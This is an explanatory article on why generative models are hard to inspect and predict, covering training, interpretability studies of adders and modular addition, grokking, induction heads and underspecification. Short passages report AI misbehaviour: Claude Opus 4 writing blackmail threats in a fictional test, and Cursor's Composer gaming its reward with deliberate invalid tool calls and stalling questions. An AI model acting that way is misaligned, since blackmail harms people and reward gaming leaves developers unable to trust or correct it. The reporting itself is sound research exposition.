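# Why generative AI is hard to inspect and predict: learned procedures, hidden computation and variable output

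## What opacity and unpredictability mean for a generative model

A generative model is a trained computer system that produces new text, images or other data in response to an input. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude use models that write text, and other models make pictures from written descriptions. Engineers build these systems by writing a program that adjusts a very large set of numbers, often billions, until the outputs are good enough. They do not write down the steps that lead from a question to its answer, so whatever steps the finished model follows are somewhere in those numbers.

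People often complain that generative models are both opaque and unpredictable. A system is opaque when it is hard to find out how it reached its output, even with access to its parts. It is unpredictable when it is hard to say in advance what it will output or be able to do. A system can have either property without the other.

### Adding two numbers, by rule and by network

A programmer can write the school method for adding two long numbers in a few lines of code. The program starts at the right and adds the two digits in each column, plus any carry. If the total is ten or more, it writes down the last digit of the total and carries one to the next column. Anyone who can read the code can see why it works and predict what it will do with numbers nobody has tried.

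A neural network can do the same job without containing anything that looks like an instruction. It consists of small units of arithmetic, called neurons, arranged in layers that feed into one another. A neuron multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds the products and a constant, and usually passes the total through a simple function, commonly one that replaces negative totals with zero. Training adjusts the weights, which normally stay fixed once the model is in use. The numbers a layer produces while processing an input are called its activations, and they change with every input.

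Suppose *s* is the sum of two digits and the incoming carry. One neuron computes max(0, *s* − 9) and another computes max(0, *s* − 10). Subtracting the second from the first gives 0 when *s* is 9 or less and 1 when *s* is 10 or more, which is the carry. For 7 + 5, *s* is 12, the neurons give 3 and 2, and the carry is 1. Subtracting ten times the carry from *s* leaves the digit 2. These weights are easy to read because a person chose them for a purpose. Training may instead spread the same step over a dozen neurons, with weights like 0.83 and −1.27, and each of those neurons may also contribute to other computations.

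The machine learning researcher Dimitris Papailiopoulos runs a public contest, AdderBoard, for the smallest transformer that can add two ten-digit numbers with at least 99% accuracy on 10,000 random test pairs. (Transformers, the network design behind most current language models, use a mechanism called attention to move information between positions in the text.) The contest has separate tables for networks with trained weights and networks with weights set by hand. By April 2026 the smallest trained entry had 62 adjustable numbers and the smallest hand-set entry had 10. An AI research agent has since designed an adder with 5, which got all 10,010 test sums right, according to *Infinity Machine* (2026). The designer of a hand-set adder can explain what each number is for, and two of the entries list a carry step built from a pair of hinges much like the pair above. For a trained adder, the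 test score shows that the network adds, but someone still has to investigate how it does so.

*Understanding Addition in Transformers* (2024) did this for a trained transformer with a single layer. The researchers found that the model split the sum into parallel streams, one per digit, and used different algorithms for the first, middle and last digits of the answer, which is not how schools teach addition. They had every weight from the start but still had to investigate to find the procedure, even though the network was about as small as any that people study and the task is one that everyone understands.

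### From a prompt to a page of text or a picture

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words, word fragments or single characters. The program turns each token of the prompt into a list of numbers and sends these lists through the network's layers. The network then outputs a score for every token that could come next. One such run is called a forward pass. The surrounding software picks a token, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and runs the network again on the longer text. A 500-word answer takes several hundred forward passes. Papailiopoulos's rules require the same process for addition. The network must produce the digits of the sum one at a time, with each digit fed back in, and the surrounding code may not keep track of the carry.

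A network that uses all its weights on every token performs roughly one multiplication per weight per token. With ten billion weights, a person doing one multiplication a second would need more than 300 years to check the arithmetic for a single token, although a computer can easily log every multiplication.

Many image generators work by removing noise. During training, a program adds random noise to existing pictures and adjusts the network until it can estimate which part of a noisy picture is noise. To make a new picture, the system starts with noise alone. The network estimates the noise, using the user's description as a guide, and the program subtracts part of that estimate and passes the result back to the network. Over some tens of rounds, rough shapes appear, then details. Many systems do all this on a compressed version of the image and expand it at the end. Different starting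 noise produces a different picture for the same description. An engineer can save the picture at every round and still be unable to explain why, for example, a window appeared on the left.

### Hard to explain and hard to predict

Opacity and unpredictability are separate properties. It is easy to explain why each face of a fair die comes up equally often, but nobody can predict the next throw. Someone who has never opened a pocket calculator can correctly predict that it will give 102 for 17 × 6, without knowing how the chip computes it.

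Statisticians call uncertainty that comes from chance *aleatory*, after the Latin word for a die, and uncertainty that comes from missing knowledge *epistemic*. *Perceived System Predictability* (2026) reports interviews with people about AI systems and presents a questionnaire that includes both ideas. One interviewee expected a system to become "more and more predictable" with experience. That is a reasonable hope for epistemic uncertainty, but experience does not help anyone predict a chance outcome, such as the next throw of a die. Text generators usually involve both kinds of uncertainty. Even if a generator picks tokens without any randomness, a user still has to guess what an unfamiliar procedure will do with a prompt that nobody has tried.

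As with a calculator, people can forecast an opaque system's behavior from its track record without understanding its mechanism. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) proposes a separate predictor that estimates, before the system runs, whether it will succeed or behave safely on a given task. The predictor need not model the system's inner workings. This can work well where new cases resemble old ones, but the calculator example makes the method look somewhat better than it is. Arithmetic has right answers that do not depend on the calculator, so anyone who can multiply can work out what a working calculator will display. Users have no such independent standard for a poem or for advice on an unusual legal problem, so being unable to inspect the mechanism does make the output harder to predict. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026)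 counts unpredictability for users among the drawbacks of opacity in text and image generators.

### Who finds the model opaque

In 2016, Jenna Burrell distinguished three sources of opacity in machine learning. Companies and governments keep systems secret. Most people lack the training to read code or follow the mathematics. And because of its scale and form, the learned computation does not match the way people reason, so even an expert with full access cannot follow it.

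Secrecy affects users, outside researchers and regulators much more than the company that holds the weights and training data. Lack of technical training affects most users but hardly any developers. In principle, a developer can remove the secrecy by publishing, and a user can reduce the lack of training by studying. The scale and form of the computation affect everyone. *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, by the philosopher Kathleen Creel, deals only with this last kind of opacity, which troubles even skilled people who build and use the systems. Developers admit to it freely. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes research on their inner workings in its *Transformer Circuits Thread*. In late 2025, the team wrote at the top of that page that "nobody really knows how they work internally", referring to large language models. The same page lists dozens of partial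 findings, so the team means that no one has a full account.

The standard philosophical definition of opacity comes from work on computer simulations. Humphreys (2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, calls a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not know, at that time, every element of the process that matters for knowledge. The process is *essentially* opaque to someone whose nature makes it impossible to know them all. Opacity therefore depends on the person and the time. A model with secret weights is opaque to a customer, but may become less so if the weights leak. Humphreys thought most simulations were essentially opaque to humans because they run too many steps, too fast, for any person or group to follow.

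Creel objects that speed doesn't make a computation opaque, since even the simplest sum on a modern computer runs too fast to watch, yet anyone can go through it afterwards. Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, questions which elements of a computation are supposed to matter. If they are large chunks, there are few enough that a scientist can know what each one produced, and if they are single additions, it is doubtful that each one matters. Beisbart proposes instead that a method is more opaque the harder it is for people to know and understand why its outcomes arise.

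Beisbart's version fits neural networks better, because a person could check every multiplication in a 62-weight adder by hand and still not see why it gets its sums right. Humphreys recognized this problem too. He quoted the physicist Steven Weinberg on a computer that tracks every molecule in a glass of water, whose owner would have "a mountain of computer tape" and would still have to find the turbulence and the temperature in it. In later work, which *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) reviews, Humphreys described deep networks as opaque in their representations, meaning that what they store may not correspond to any concept people have words for. Humphreys and a co-author left open whether some of it is permanently unknowable, which would make a large network essentially opaque rather than just very hard to understand.

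### The "black box myth"

Some critics think that talk of black boxes is mostly marketing. Salvaggio (2025) wrote *The Black Box Myth* in response to press coverage of a test in which Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4, given a fictional engineer's emails, wrote blackmail threats in 84% of runs. Salvaggio argues that the result was no mystery. Engineers know how language models work. The models relate words to one another in a mathematical space and produce text that fits the prompt, and this prompt was a set-up for blackmail. On this view, the air of mystery helps companies sell their products and draws attention away from things they choose to keep secret but could disclose tomorrow, such as the training data and the hidden instructions they put in front of a user's text.

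Much of this is right. Secrecy is a choice, and a company should not be able to present it as a consequence of the mathematics. A network's designers know every connection in its architecture. But Salvaggio also concedes that "we don't know how the neural nets process all that math", which is most of what researchers mean by a black box.

Knowing a network's arithmetic is different from knowing the procedure that the arithmetic carries out. Under AdderBoard's test, an entry is legitimate if someone could swap in different weights and use exactly the same code for a different task. You can therefore learn almost nothing about what a network does from the code that runs it, and a person could know that code by heart without knowing whether the network adds or translates. Creel distinguishes between knowing which algorithm a system follows, knowing how the code realises that algorithm, and knowing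 what happened in a particular run. Developers of a language model can have a complete record of any run, and they know the training algorithm very well, but they mostly don't know the algorithm that training produced.

The explanation that a model "produces text that fits the prompt" covers right and wrong answers alike. In *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, Queloz and Beckmann (2026) observe that purely mathematical descriptions of a language model apply equally to an accurate diagnosis and a ludicrous one. Even with a complete specification of a forward pass, a doctor would need more information to tell whether the model had followed the causes of the disease or matched a surface pattern in the wording.

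Researchers can know every part of a machine and still fail to find the procedure it follows, even when people designed the machine. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, used the standard methods of brain science to study a simulated chip from an early games console, with a complete record of its 3,510 transistors and their connections. They disabled the transistors one at a time. Disabling 1,565 of them had no effect, disabling any of another 1,560 stopped all three test games, and disabling some of the rest stopped only one game. It would be a mistake to conclude that a transistor needed only for Donkey Kong is dedicated to that game, because the transistors carry out simple functions, such as addition, that each game uses in its own way. The methods found real structure in the data but did not come close to explaining how the chip processes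 information. Jonas and Kording could tell because engineers already had the right explanation for the chip, but no one has such an explanation to check against for a trained network.

Tools have improved since then, and a recent experiment gives some idea of how much. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra write the weights of a small network that plays the video game Breakout, with no training involved. Astra set only 4% of the weights and left the rest at zero. The network was built to a plan, and two AI models each recovered that plan by analysing the weights, without being able to run the network. Each model translated the network into ordinary code, and both programs made the same move as the network in all 49,189 game positions that the team tried.

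Networks that had learned by playing were harder to interpret. Training had set nearly all their weights, mostly to small values. When Goworek and colleagues showed Astra the weights of one that had learned Whac-A-Mole, it found all nine holes and named the game in each of three runs, but it thought the player collected a mole by stepping on it, when the player actually has to stand there and whack it. The comparison is not quite fair, since Astra had no tools for this task, while the translators had Python and, in the main test, the rules of the game. Still, every number was visible in both tasks, and from the trained network's numbers Astra could work out where things were on the board but not how the game was played.

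## How training produces procedures that nobody wrote

Language models get their weights from training, as the Whac-A-Mole network does, but their training uses far more data and has several stages. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* lists data preparation, pre-training and post-training, followed by evaluation and improvement after release. In pre-training, a network learns to predict text. Post-training then turns it into an assistant that answers questions and follows instructions.

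### Predicting the next token

A new network starts with random weights, so its first predictions are useless. The training program feeds it a passage of existing text, and at each position the network scores every token in its vocabulary. A standard formula, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. The program then checks which token came next in the passage. Researchers call this method *self-supervised* because the text already contains the correct answers, so nobody has to label it.

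The program measures how bad the predictions were with a number called the loss. For a passage of *N* tokens, the usual choice is the cross-entropy:

*L* = −(1/*N*) Σ log *p*(*x*ₜ | *x*₁, …, *x*ₜ₋₁)

The sum runs over all positions *t*, and *p* is the probability the network gave to the token that actually came next, given the tokens before it. If the passage reads "The capital of France is Paris" and the network gave "Paris" a probability of 0.2, that token adds −log 0.2, or about 1.61, to the sum. A probability of 0.9 would have added 0.11, and a probability of 0.01 would have added 4.61.

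The program then works out, for every weight, how fast the loss would rise or fall if that weight went up slightly. The full list of these rates is called the gradient. The rates for the output scores are easy to calculate, because each one is the token's probability, minus one if the token was correct. The rate for "Paris" is 0.2 − 1 = −0.8, so raising its score would lower the loss. If the network gave "Lyon" a probability of 0.1, its rate is +0.1, and its score should come down a little. An algorithm called backpropagation works back through the layers from these output rates to calculate the rates for all the weights that contributed.

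Finally, the program moves each weight *w* a small distance in the direction that lowers the loss:

*w* ← *w* − *η* · ∂*L*/∂*w*

Here ∂*L*/∂*w* is the rate for that weight, and *η*, the learning rate, is a small number that the developers choose. With a learning rate of 0.001, a weight of 0.500 whose rate is 2 becomes 0.498. The steps have to be small because the gradient only describes how the loss changes near the current weights. The program then repeats the process with more text, over trillions of tokens for a large model. This is called gradient descent, and practical versions add refinements but keep the same loop. Image generators are trained this way too, usually with a loss that measures the error in their noise estimates.

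None of these steps refers to France or specifies how to look up a capital. The network might lower its loss by storing the whole sentence, linking countries to cities, or using some method that no one has thought of, and gradient descent makes whichever change reduces the loss.

### Training on preferences and on checkable answers

After pre-training, a network continues whatever text it is given. If a user gives it a question, it may well produce more questions, as if continuing a page of exam problems. Developers usually begin to correct this by training the network on example conversations, with the same cross-entropy loss. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the network writes whole answers, each answer receives a number called a reward, and the training program adjusts the weights to make answers with high rewards more probable.

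The reward can come from people. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that in reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers convert human preferences into a reward model and then train the language model to produce the responses people prefer. Raters look at two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. The reward model, a second network, learns to give each answer a score *r*, typically by treating the chance that people prefer answer A to answer B as 1/(1 + e^−(*r*A − *r*B)), so a lead of 2 points corresponds to an 88% chance. The trained reward model can score far more answers than people could read. The raters judged only finished answers, without knowing how the language model computed them. Nobody wrote down the reward model's standards either, because it learned them in training.

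For some tasks, a program can check the model's answer by comparing it with a known solution or by running code against tests, and training can use the result as a reward. Such rewards became central to the reasoning models of 2024 to 2026, which write out long chains of thought before answering. The Chinese company DeepSeek published an influential example, R1, in January 2025. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), the first version, R1-Zero, skipped the example conversations and learned only from rules that rewarded correct answers in the required format.

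DeepSeek's method has the model write several answers to one question and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. Suppose a right answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and two out of eight answers are right. The average is then 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right answer scores (1 − 0.25)/0.43, or about +1.7, and each wrong one about −0.6. The program then makes the tokens of the right answers more probable and those of the wrong answers less probable. A useless step in the middle of a right answer is reinforced as much as the step that solved the problem.

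During this training, R1's written reasoning began to include checks on its own work and second attempts. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that such behaviors "appeared to emerge organically". The base model had already been trained on much text in which people correct themselves, so this later training probably strengthened an existing pattern, but no one had told the model when or how to check its work.

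DeepSeek did not reward each step of the reasoning. One reason, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), is that a model can learn to write wrong steps that look right to the scorer. Scoring the steps would still not specify the internal method, because the scorer evaluates the written reasoning and not the activations that produced it.

Cursor's developers trained the code editor's Tab model, which suggests a programmer's next edit, by choosing a goal and leaving the method open. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, gives a simplified reward of 0.75 for a suggestion the user accepts, −0.25 for one the user rejects, and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, a suggestion earns 0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25 on average, so the best policy is to make a suggestion only when *p* is above 25%. Nobody programmed a way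 to estimate *p*. The developers presume that the model represents it somewhere, "but we leave that up to the optimizer".

Sometimes the optimizer finds a method that the developers don't want. Cursor's model Composer writes code and issues tool calls, which are commands to read files or run programs. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain that they originally threw out training examples with invalid tool calls. Composer learned to avoid negative reward by issuing an invalid call on tasks where it was likely to fail. The team fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures. Composer also learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions, because it could not lose reward for code it had not written. The team noticed when the share of responses with edits fell, and changed the reward.

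### A procedure that researchers worked out in full

Developers can catch tricks like these because they show up in behavior. Finding the procedure behind a correct answer is harder. The best-known success is with a tiny transformer that learned modular addition, in which the count returns to zero when it reaches a fixed number, the modulus, like the hours on a clock. With a modulus of 7, 5 + 4 is 2, because 9 is 2 more than 7.

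Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained networks to add two numbers, *a* and *b*, modulo 113. Their main network had one layer with 512 neurons. It received the numbers as arbitrary symbols, with no indication that 5 comes after 4, and had to score each of the 113 possible answers. A programmer would add the numbers and subtract 113 if the sum was 113 or more. The network instead learned to turn the numbers into angles.

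With the smaller modulus, imagine seven points spaced evenly around a circle. The angle between neighbors is *w* = 2π/7. The number 5 sits at angle 5*w* and the number 4 at angle 4*w*, and the network stores each angle as its cosine and sine. To add the numbers it has to add the angles, which it can do with two identities from school trigonometry:

cos(*w*(*a*+*b*)) = cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

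sin(*w*(*a*+*b*)) = sin(*wa*) cos(*wb*) + cos(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

For 5 and 4, the first line gives (−0.22)(−0.90) − (−0.97)(−0.43), or about −0.22, and the second gives about 0.97. These are the cosine and sine of the angle for 2. The network doesn't need to subtract 7 because a full turn around the circle returns to the same point.

It then compares the combined angle with the angle of every candidate answer *c*, using a third identity:

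cos(*w*(*a*+*b*−*c*)) = cos(*w*(*a*+*b*)) cos(*wc*) + sin(*w*(*a*+*b*)) sin(*wc*)

When *c* is right, *a*+*b*−*c* is zero or a whole number of turns, and the cosine reaches its maximum of 1. For *c* = 2, *a*+*b*−*c* is 7, and cos(2π) = 1. For *c* = 3, it is 6, and cos(12π/7) is about 0.62. The table gives the scores for all seven candidates, along with a second wave that goes around the circle twice as fast.

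| Candidate *c* | Score with *w* = 2π/7 | Score with *w* = 4π/7 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| **2** | **1.00** | **1.00** | **2.00** |
| 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |
| 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |

One wave is enough to give the right answer the highest score, but only by a small margin. The second wave peaks at the same place and mostly differs from the first elsewhere, so the margin over the runner-up grows from 0.38 to 1.60. Extra waves matter much more with 113 points on the circle, because the slowest wave gives the right answer a score of 1 and the nearest wrong answer 0.998. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied used five waves, which go around 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 times as fast as the slowest one. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and the nearest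 wrong answer about −2.

Several kinds of evidence supported this account. The team first noticed that the activations rose and fell regularly as the inputs changed. A Fourier transform, which splits a pattern into waves, then showed that the weights representing the input numbers had significant content at only six frequencies, five of which the rest of the network used. When the team checked the trigonometry, they found that for each of these five frequencies, the output weights picked out two combinations of neurons that closely matched the cosine and sine of *w*(*a*+*b*), with more than 90% of the variance explained. A weighted sum of the five cosine terms explained 95% of the variation in the network's scores. For 433 of the 512 individual neurons, a simple formula with a single frequency explained over 85% of the variance of each.

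A good fit could still be a coincidence, or a side effect of some other mechanism, so the researchers also altered the network. Removing any one of the five frequencies from its output made the loss much worse. Removing everything except those five cut the loss by 70%, which means that the rest of the output had been slightly harmful. Replacing the 433 neurons with their formulas left the accuracy unchanged. When the researchers deleted just the ten combinations of neurons that carry the sines and cosines, the loss rose to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 of a network that gives all 113 answers equal probability.

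This is about as complete as explanations of trained networks get, and it took a lot of manual work on one small network trained for a single task. Training can also produce different algorithms for the same task. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 along parallel paths, one for the rough size of the sum and one for its last digit. That account covers only a fraction of what the model computes.

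Explaining why training finds waves is also harder than showing that they work. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) points out that a network's ability to do modular addition with waves does not mean that gradient descent has to discover them. The paper studies a simple two-layer network and tries to derive the waves from statistics of the training examples. Three years after researchers had read the procedure out of the weights, others were still working out how training produced it.

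### The sudden switch from memorizing to generalizing

Nanda and colleagues trained the same network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers and tested it on the rest. It soon got every training pair right by memorizing the answers, but it did badly on the test pairs. Test accuracy did not visibly improve for thousands more passes through the training data, then climbed quickly to nearly 100% after about 10,000 passes. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) first reported this kind of delayed jump in *Grokking*, and researchers still call it grokking.

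Since Nanda and colleagues knew the final algorithm, they could look for early traces of it in saved copies of the network. They tested how well each copy did with only the five key frequencies, and how well it did on the training pairs without them. Up to about pass 1,400, the network memorized and made no use of the five frequencies. Between passes 1,400 and 9,400, the wave method gradually took over on the training pairs, although the ordinary training and test losses hardly moved. Test accuracy jumped only between passes 9,400 and 14,000, when the general wave method was already in place and the network shed what it had memorized.

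Weight decay, a common addition to training that shrinks every weight slightly at each step, seems to drive the change. It favors solutions that can do the job with smaller weights. The wave method handles all pairs with less total weight than a memorized list, so it gradually replaces the list. Without weight decay or some similar pressure, the networks never switched. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) gives a theoretical account with the same general order, in which memorization comes first and weight decay then removes noise and sharpens the waves.

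According to the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), Vikrant Varma and colleagues also tested the idea that two solutions compete by using it to predict two effects that no one had reported, and they found both. A network that has generalized can go back to memorizing if training continues on much less data. A network trained on an intermediate amount of data can make the late jump but reach only partial accuracy.

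The long delay in grokking occurs only under fairly particular conditions. When Nanda and colleagues supplied enough training data, the gap between training and test performance disappeared. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, produced grokking with images, language and molecules, and eliminated it in the arithmetic tasks where it was first seen. These results give little reason to expect a large language model to make no progress for months and then suddenly understand everything. More generally, grokking shows that a score can hide changes in how a network works. For 8,000 passes the network was replacing one procedure with another, and someone who watched only its accuracy would have seen no change. The researchers had to know the finished algorithm before they could track its growth, and they could not predict when test accuracy would jump.

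### What "self-learning" means

People often call generative AI "self-learning", which is true in the sense that networks find their own procedures and pre-training needs no human labels. But developers choose the data, the loss and the rewards, and decide when to stop. The term also wrongly suggests that most chatbots keep learning from everyone who talks to them. S&P Global (2026) calls this a common misperception and notes that most deployed generative systems do not update their weights while answering. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, an explainer from early 2026, telling a model during a chat that it did a good job has no effect on its weights.

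A chatbot can nevertheless seem to learn during a conversation. If a user corrects the spelling of a name, the correction becomes part of the text that the model processes on every later forward pass, so the model can use it. The correction is not carried into a new conversation unless the product has a memory feature, which saves facts about the user in a separate database and later adds some of them to the text the model processes. Transformer compares the model to the hero of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and has to check his notes.

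Conversations can also affect the weights more slowly, through periodic retraining. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* states that ChatGPT improves through further training on people's conversations unless they opt out. The company collects data, trains a new version and releases it to everyone, so a user's remark may slightly influence a later model without changing the current one. ChatGPT has separate settings for memory and model training, and OpenAI says it uses temporary chats for neither.

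Researchers use the term *continual learning* only for systems that keep acquiring knowledge and skills after release without losing the old ones. The main obstacle is *catastrophic forgetting*. A network stores different things in overlapping sets of weights, so changing the weights to learn something new tends to damage what the network learned before. Google has tried several remedies. Its Titans design adds a small memory network whose weights change during use while the main model stays frozen, and its HOPE model has some weights that change quickly and others that change slowly. HOPE had at most 1.3 billion weights, a small fraction of the number in a leading model. In October 2026, Google Research's *The sleep framework* proposed another approach and still described deployed language models as "largely static".

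Cursor is the clearest exception among current products. Its Tab model handles more than 400 million requests a day, and the company retrains it using data on which suggestions users accept, with about two hours between versions. In March 2026 Cursor described a similar process for Composer. The system collects billions of tokens from users' sessions, turns users' reactions into rewards, adjusts all the weights and tests the result before release, which can happen as often as every five hours. In a comparison on live users, the method raised the share of Composer's edits that stayed in the code by 2.3% and cut dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.1%.

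AIgazine reports that xAI's model Grok 4.20 goes through a weekly cycle of collecting feedback, learning and validating, which would put it in the same category as Cursor's Composer if the learning step changes the weights. Composer's weights change in batches, for all users at once, after a round of tests, and not in the middle of a conversation. The process is best thought of as periodic retraining on a very short schedule.

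Companies have good reasons to be slow to let models keep learning after release. Gradient Flow's *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?* lists problems they would need to solve first, including privacy, deliberate data poisoning and how to undo bad updates. Frequent updates also make a model harder to predict. The computer scientist Yejin Choi has warned, Transformer reports, that the results of safety tests done before release may no longer hold if the model keeps learning.

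### How a model learns from its prompt

A model can learn from earlier text in a conversation without any change to its weights, an ability researchers call *in-context learning*. Training also has to produce the procedure for doing this. A user can give a model three made-up words with made-up translations, and the model may continue the pattern correctly even though the words were not in its training data.

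The best-understood part of the mechanism is the *induction head*. Each attention layer in a transformer contains several heads, and a head is a set of weights that determines which earlier positions to take information from and what to copy. Suppose a story mentions someone called Zelbrook, which the model processes as two tokens, "Zel" and "brook". A head in an earlier layer adds to the position of "brook" the information that "Zel" came just before it. When "Zel" appears again, the induction head uses that information to locate "brook" and raises its score as the next token. In general, if A was followed by B earlier in the text, the pair of heads makes B more likely after the next A.

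Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, identify induction heads by running models on repeated sequences of random tokens. Facts learned in training can't help predict random tokens, so a head that predicts the second half from the first must be following a general rule. The researchers also argue that similar heads work when the earlier passage only resembles the current one, and that induction heads might account for most in-context learning in large models.

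Their evidence for this is much stronger for small models than for large ones. They measured in-context learning by how much easier the 500th token of a text is to predict than the 50th. In models with more than one layer, this ability improved abruptly early in training, just when induction heads appeared. When the researchers changed the network's design so that the heads could form earlier or later, the improvement also came earlier or later. In small models, switching the heads off also removed most of the ability. For large models, they acknowledge, they had mainly correlations.

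*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a later switching-off test, in which researchers disabled the induction heads in models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion weights. On a task with artificial token sequences, the two smaller models fell to chance. The largest did much worse than before but stayed above chance, so something else in it was contributing. Disabling the same number of other heads made little difference. These models are still small by current standards, and predicting artificial sequences is very different from following a page of instructions.

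Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, studied how training produces an induction head. They proved that, in a simplified transformer on a minimal task, training moves the weights within only 19 dimensions of the space of possible weights. In experiments, 3 of these dimensions accounted for the head's emergence. The time the head took to appear grew with the square of the text's length. This work gives a theory of how gradient descent produces this one mechanism, at least in a model much simpler than any chatbot.

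Another theory treats the prompt as if it changed the weights after all. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, start from the fact that in a transformer block, an attention layer feeds into an ordinary network layer. Write *A*(*x*) for what the attention layer passes on about a token *x* without the earlier text, and *A*(*C*, *x*) for what it passes on with the context *C*. The next layer multiplies this by its weights *W*. The result with the context is the same as the result without it, provided that *W* changes by

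Δ*W* = *W*(*A*(*C*, *x*) − *A*(*x*)) *A*(*x*)ᵀ / ‖*A*(*x*)‖²

The formula is easy to check with single numbers in place of lists. Let *W* be 2, and let the context raise the attention output from 3 to 4. The layer then produces 2 × 4 = 8. Without the context, the layer would need a weight of 8/3 to produce 8, an increase of 2/3. The formula gives the same increase: (2 × 1 × 3)/9 = 2/3. For a full network, Δ*W* is a table of numbers with a simple structure, called rank one, and is the smallest change that matches the layer's input exactly. Dherin and colleagues tested a more general version on a ten-layer transformer, and the calculation with the context agreed with the calculation using changed weights to about one part in a million.

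However, the computer doesn't change the weights when it processes the prompt. The equivalent change also differs for every token. If the context raises another token's attention output from 1 to 3, the weight would have to go from 2 to 6 instead of to 8/3. So no single new set of weights can exactly replace the prompt, although the team found that one averaged change approximated its effect well in a one-layer model.

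A more serious difficulty is that the equation holds for any prompt and any weights, including the random weights of an untrained network that can't learn anything from examples, so it can't by itself explain why trained models do. Dherin and colleagues also show that adding the context one token at a time produces a series of changes that looks like gradient descent. They admit that this is partly algebra, since any series of additions can be written in that form. Their better evidence comes from transformers trained to fit straight-line relationships between numbers, where the implied changes pointed in nearly the same direction as those from real training on the same examples. With a simplified form of attention and specially chosen weights, the match to one step of gradient descent is exact. They consider an exact match mathematically intractable for the kind of attention that ordinary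 language models use.

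## Why data and training objective do not settle what a model learns

Training looks for weights that give a low loss, and many different settings of the weights can do this. Some differ only in ways that don't affect the output, such as two neurons in a layer swapping places along with all their connections. Others agree on the training data but give different answers to new inputs. A training procedure is *underspecified* if it can return any of several models that do about equally well on data like the training data.

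D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, illustrate this with a standard epidemic model. Its two unknowns are the rate β at which an infected person passes the disease on and the number of days *D* that the person stays infectious. While nearly everyone is still susceptible, infections grow at the rate β − 1/*D*, so early case counts determine only this difference. A β of 0.3 with 5 infectious days gives 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1 per day, and a β of 0.15 with 20 infectious days gives 0.15 − 0.05 = 0.1. Both fit the early counts equally well, but infections peak at about 6% of the population in the first case and 30% in the second. When D'Amour and colleagues fitted the model by gradient descent, the forecast depended on the value of *D* at which the search started.

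### Equal test scores, different behavior

A neural network has far more than two unknowns. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, trained 100 copies of BERT, a Google language model from 2018, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. All the copies started from the same pre-trained weights and saw the same examples. They differed only in the order of the examples and in the starting weights of a small final layer that gives the verdict. A random number generator set both, and researchers call the number that starts the generator a seed. (Seeds also play a part when a finished model generates text, which is a separate matter.)

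On ordinary test sentences, all 100 copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. McCoy and colleagues then tested them on sentence pairs where a shortcut fails. The shortcut is to answer "yes", the first sentence implies the second, whenever the second uses only words from the first. It gives the wrong answer for "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor". On swapped sentences like these, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%, averaging 19%. Guessing would have given 50%, so most copies had learned something close to the shortcut. The ordinary test did not show this, presumably because the shortcut usually works there.

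Small differences between seeds can be noise from a limited set of test examples. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) describes 1,000 training runs for each of two sizes of BERT on another language task. The smaller model's error rate had a standard deviation of 0.80 percentage points between runs, but this would fall to an estimated 0.21 with unlimited test examples. For the larger model the figures were 2.24 and 2.08, so nearly all of its variation came from real differences between runs. Noise cannot explain a range from 0% to 66%. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) cites a later finding that McCoy's copies fall into two groups, one that uses grammar and one that relies on the shortcut, in separate valleys of the loss.

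D'Amour and colleagues found similar spreads in several fields. They trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in their seeds. On ordinary photos the average accuracy was 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated photos the average was 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, and a classifier's score on ordinary photos did little to predict its score on pixelated ones. They also trained 100 BERT-based models to rate how similar two sentences are, and all of them agreed about equally well with human ratings. They then tested whether each model rated sentences about various professions, such as "a doctor is walking", as more similar to "a woman is walking" or to "a man is walking". The correlation between a model's gender associations and the real share of women in each profession ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, depending on the seeds.

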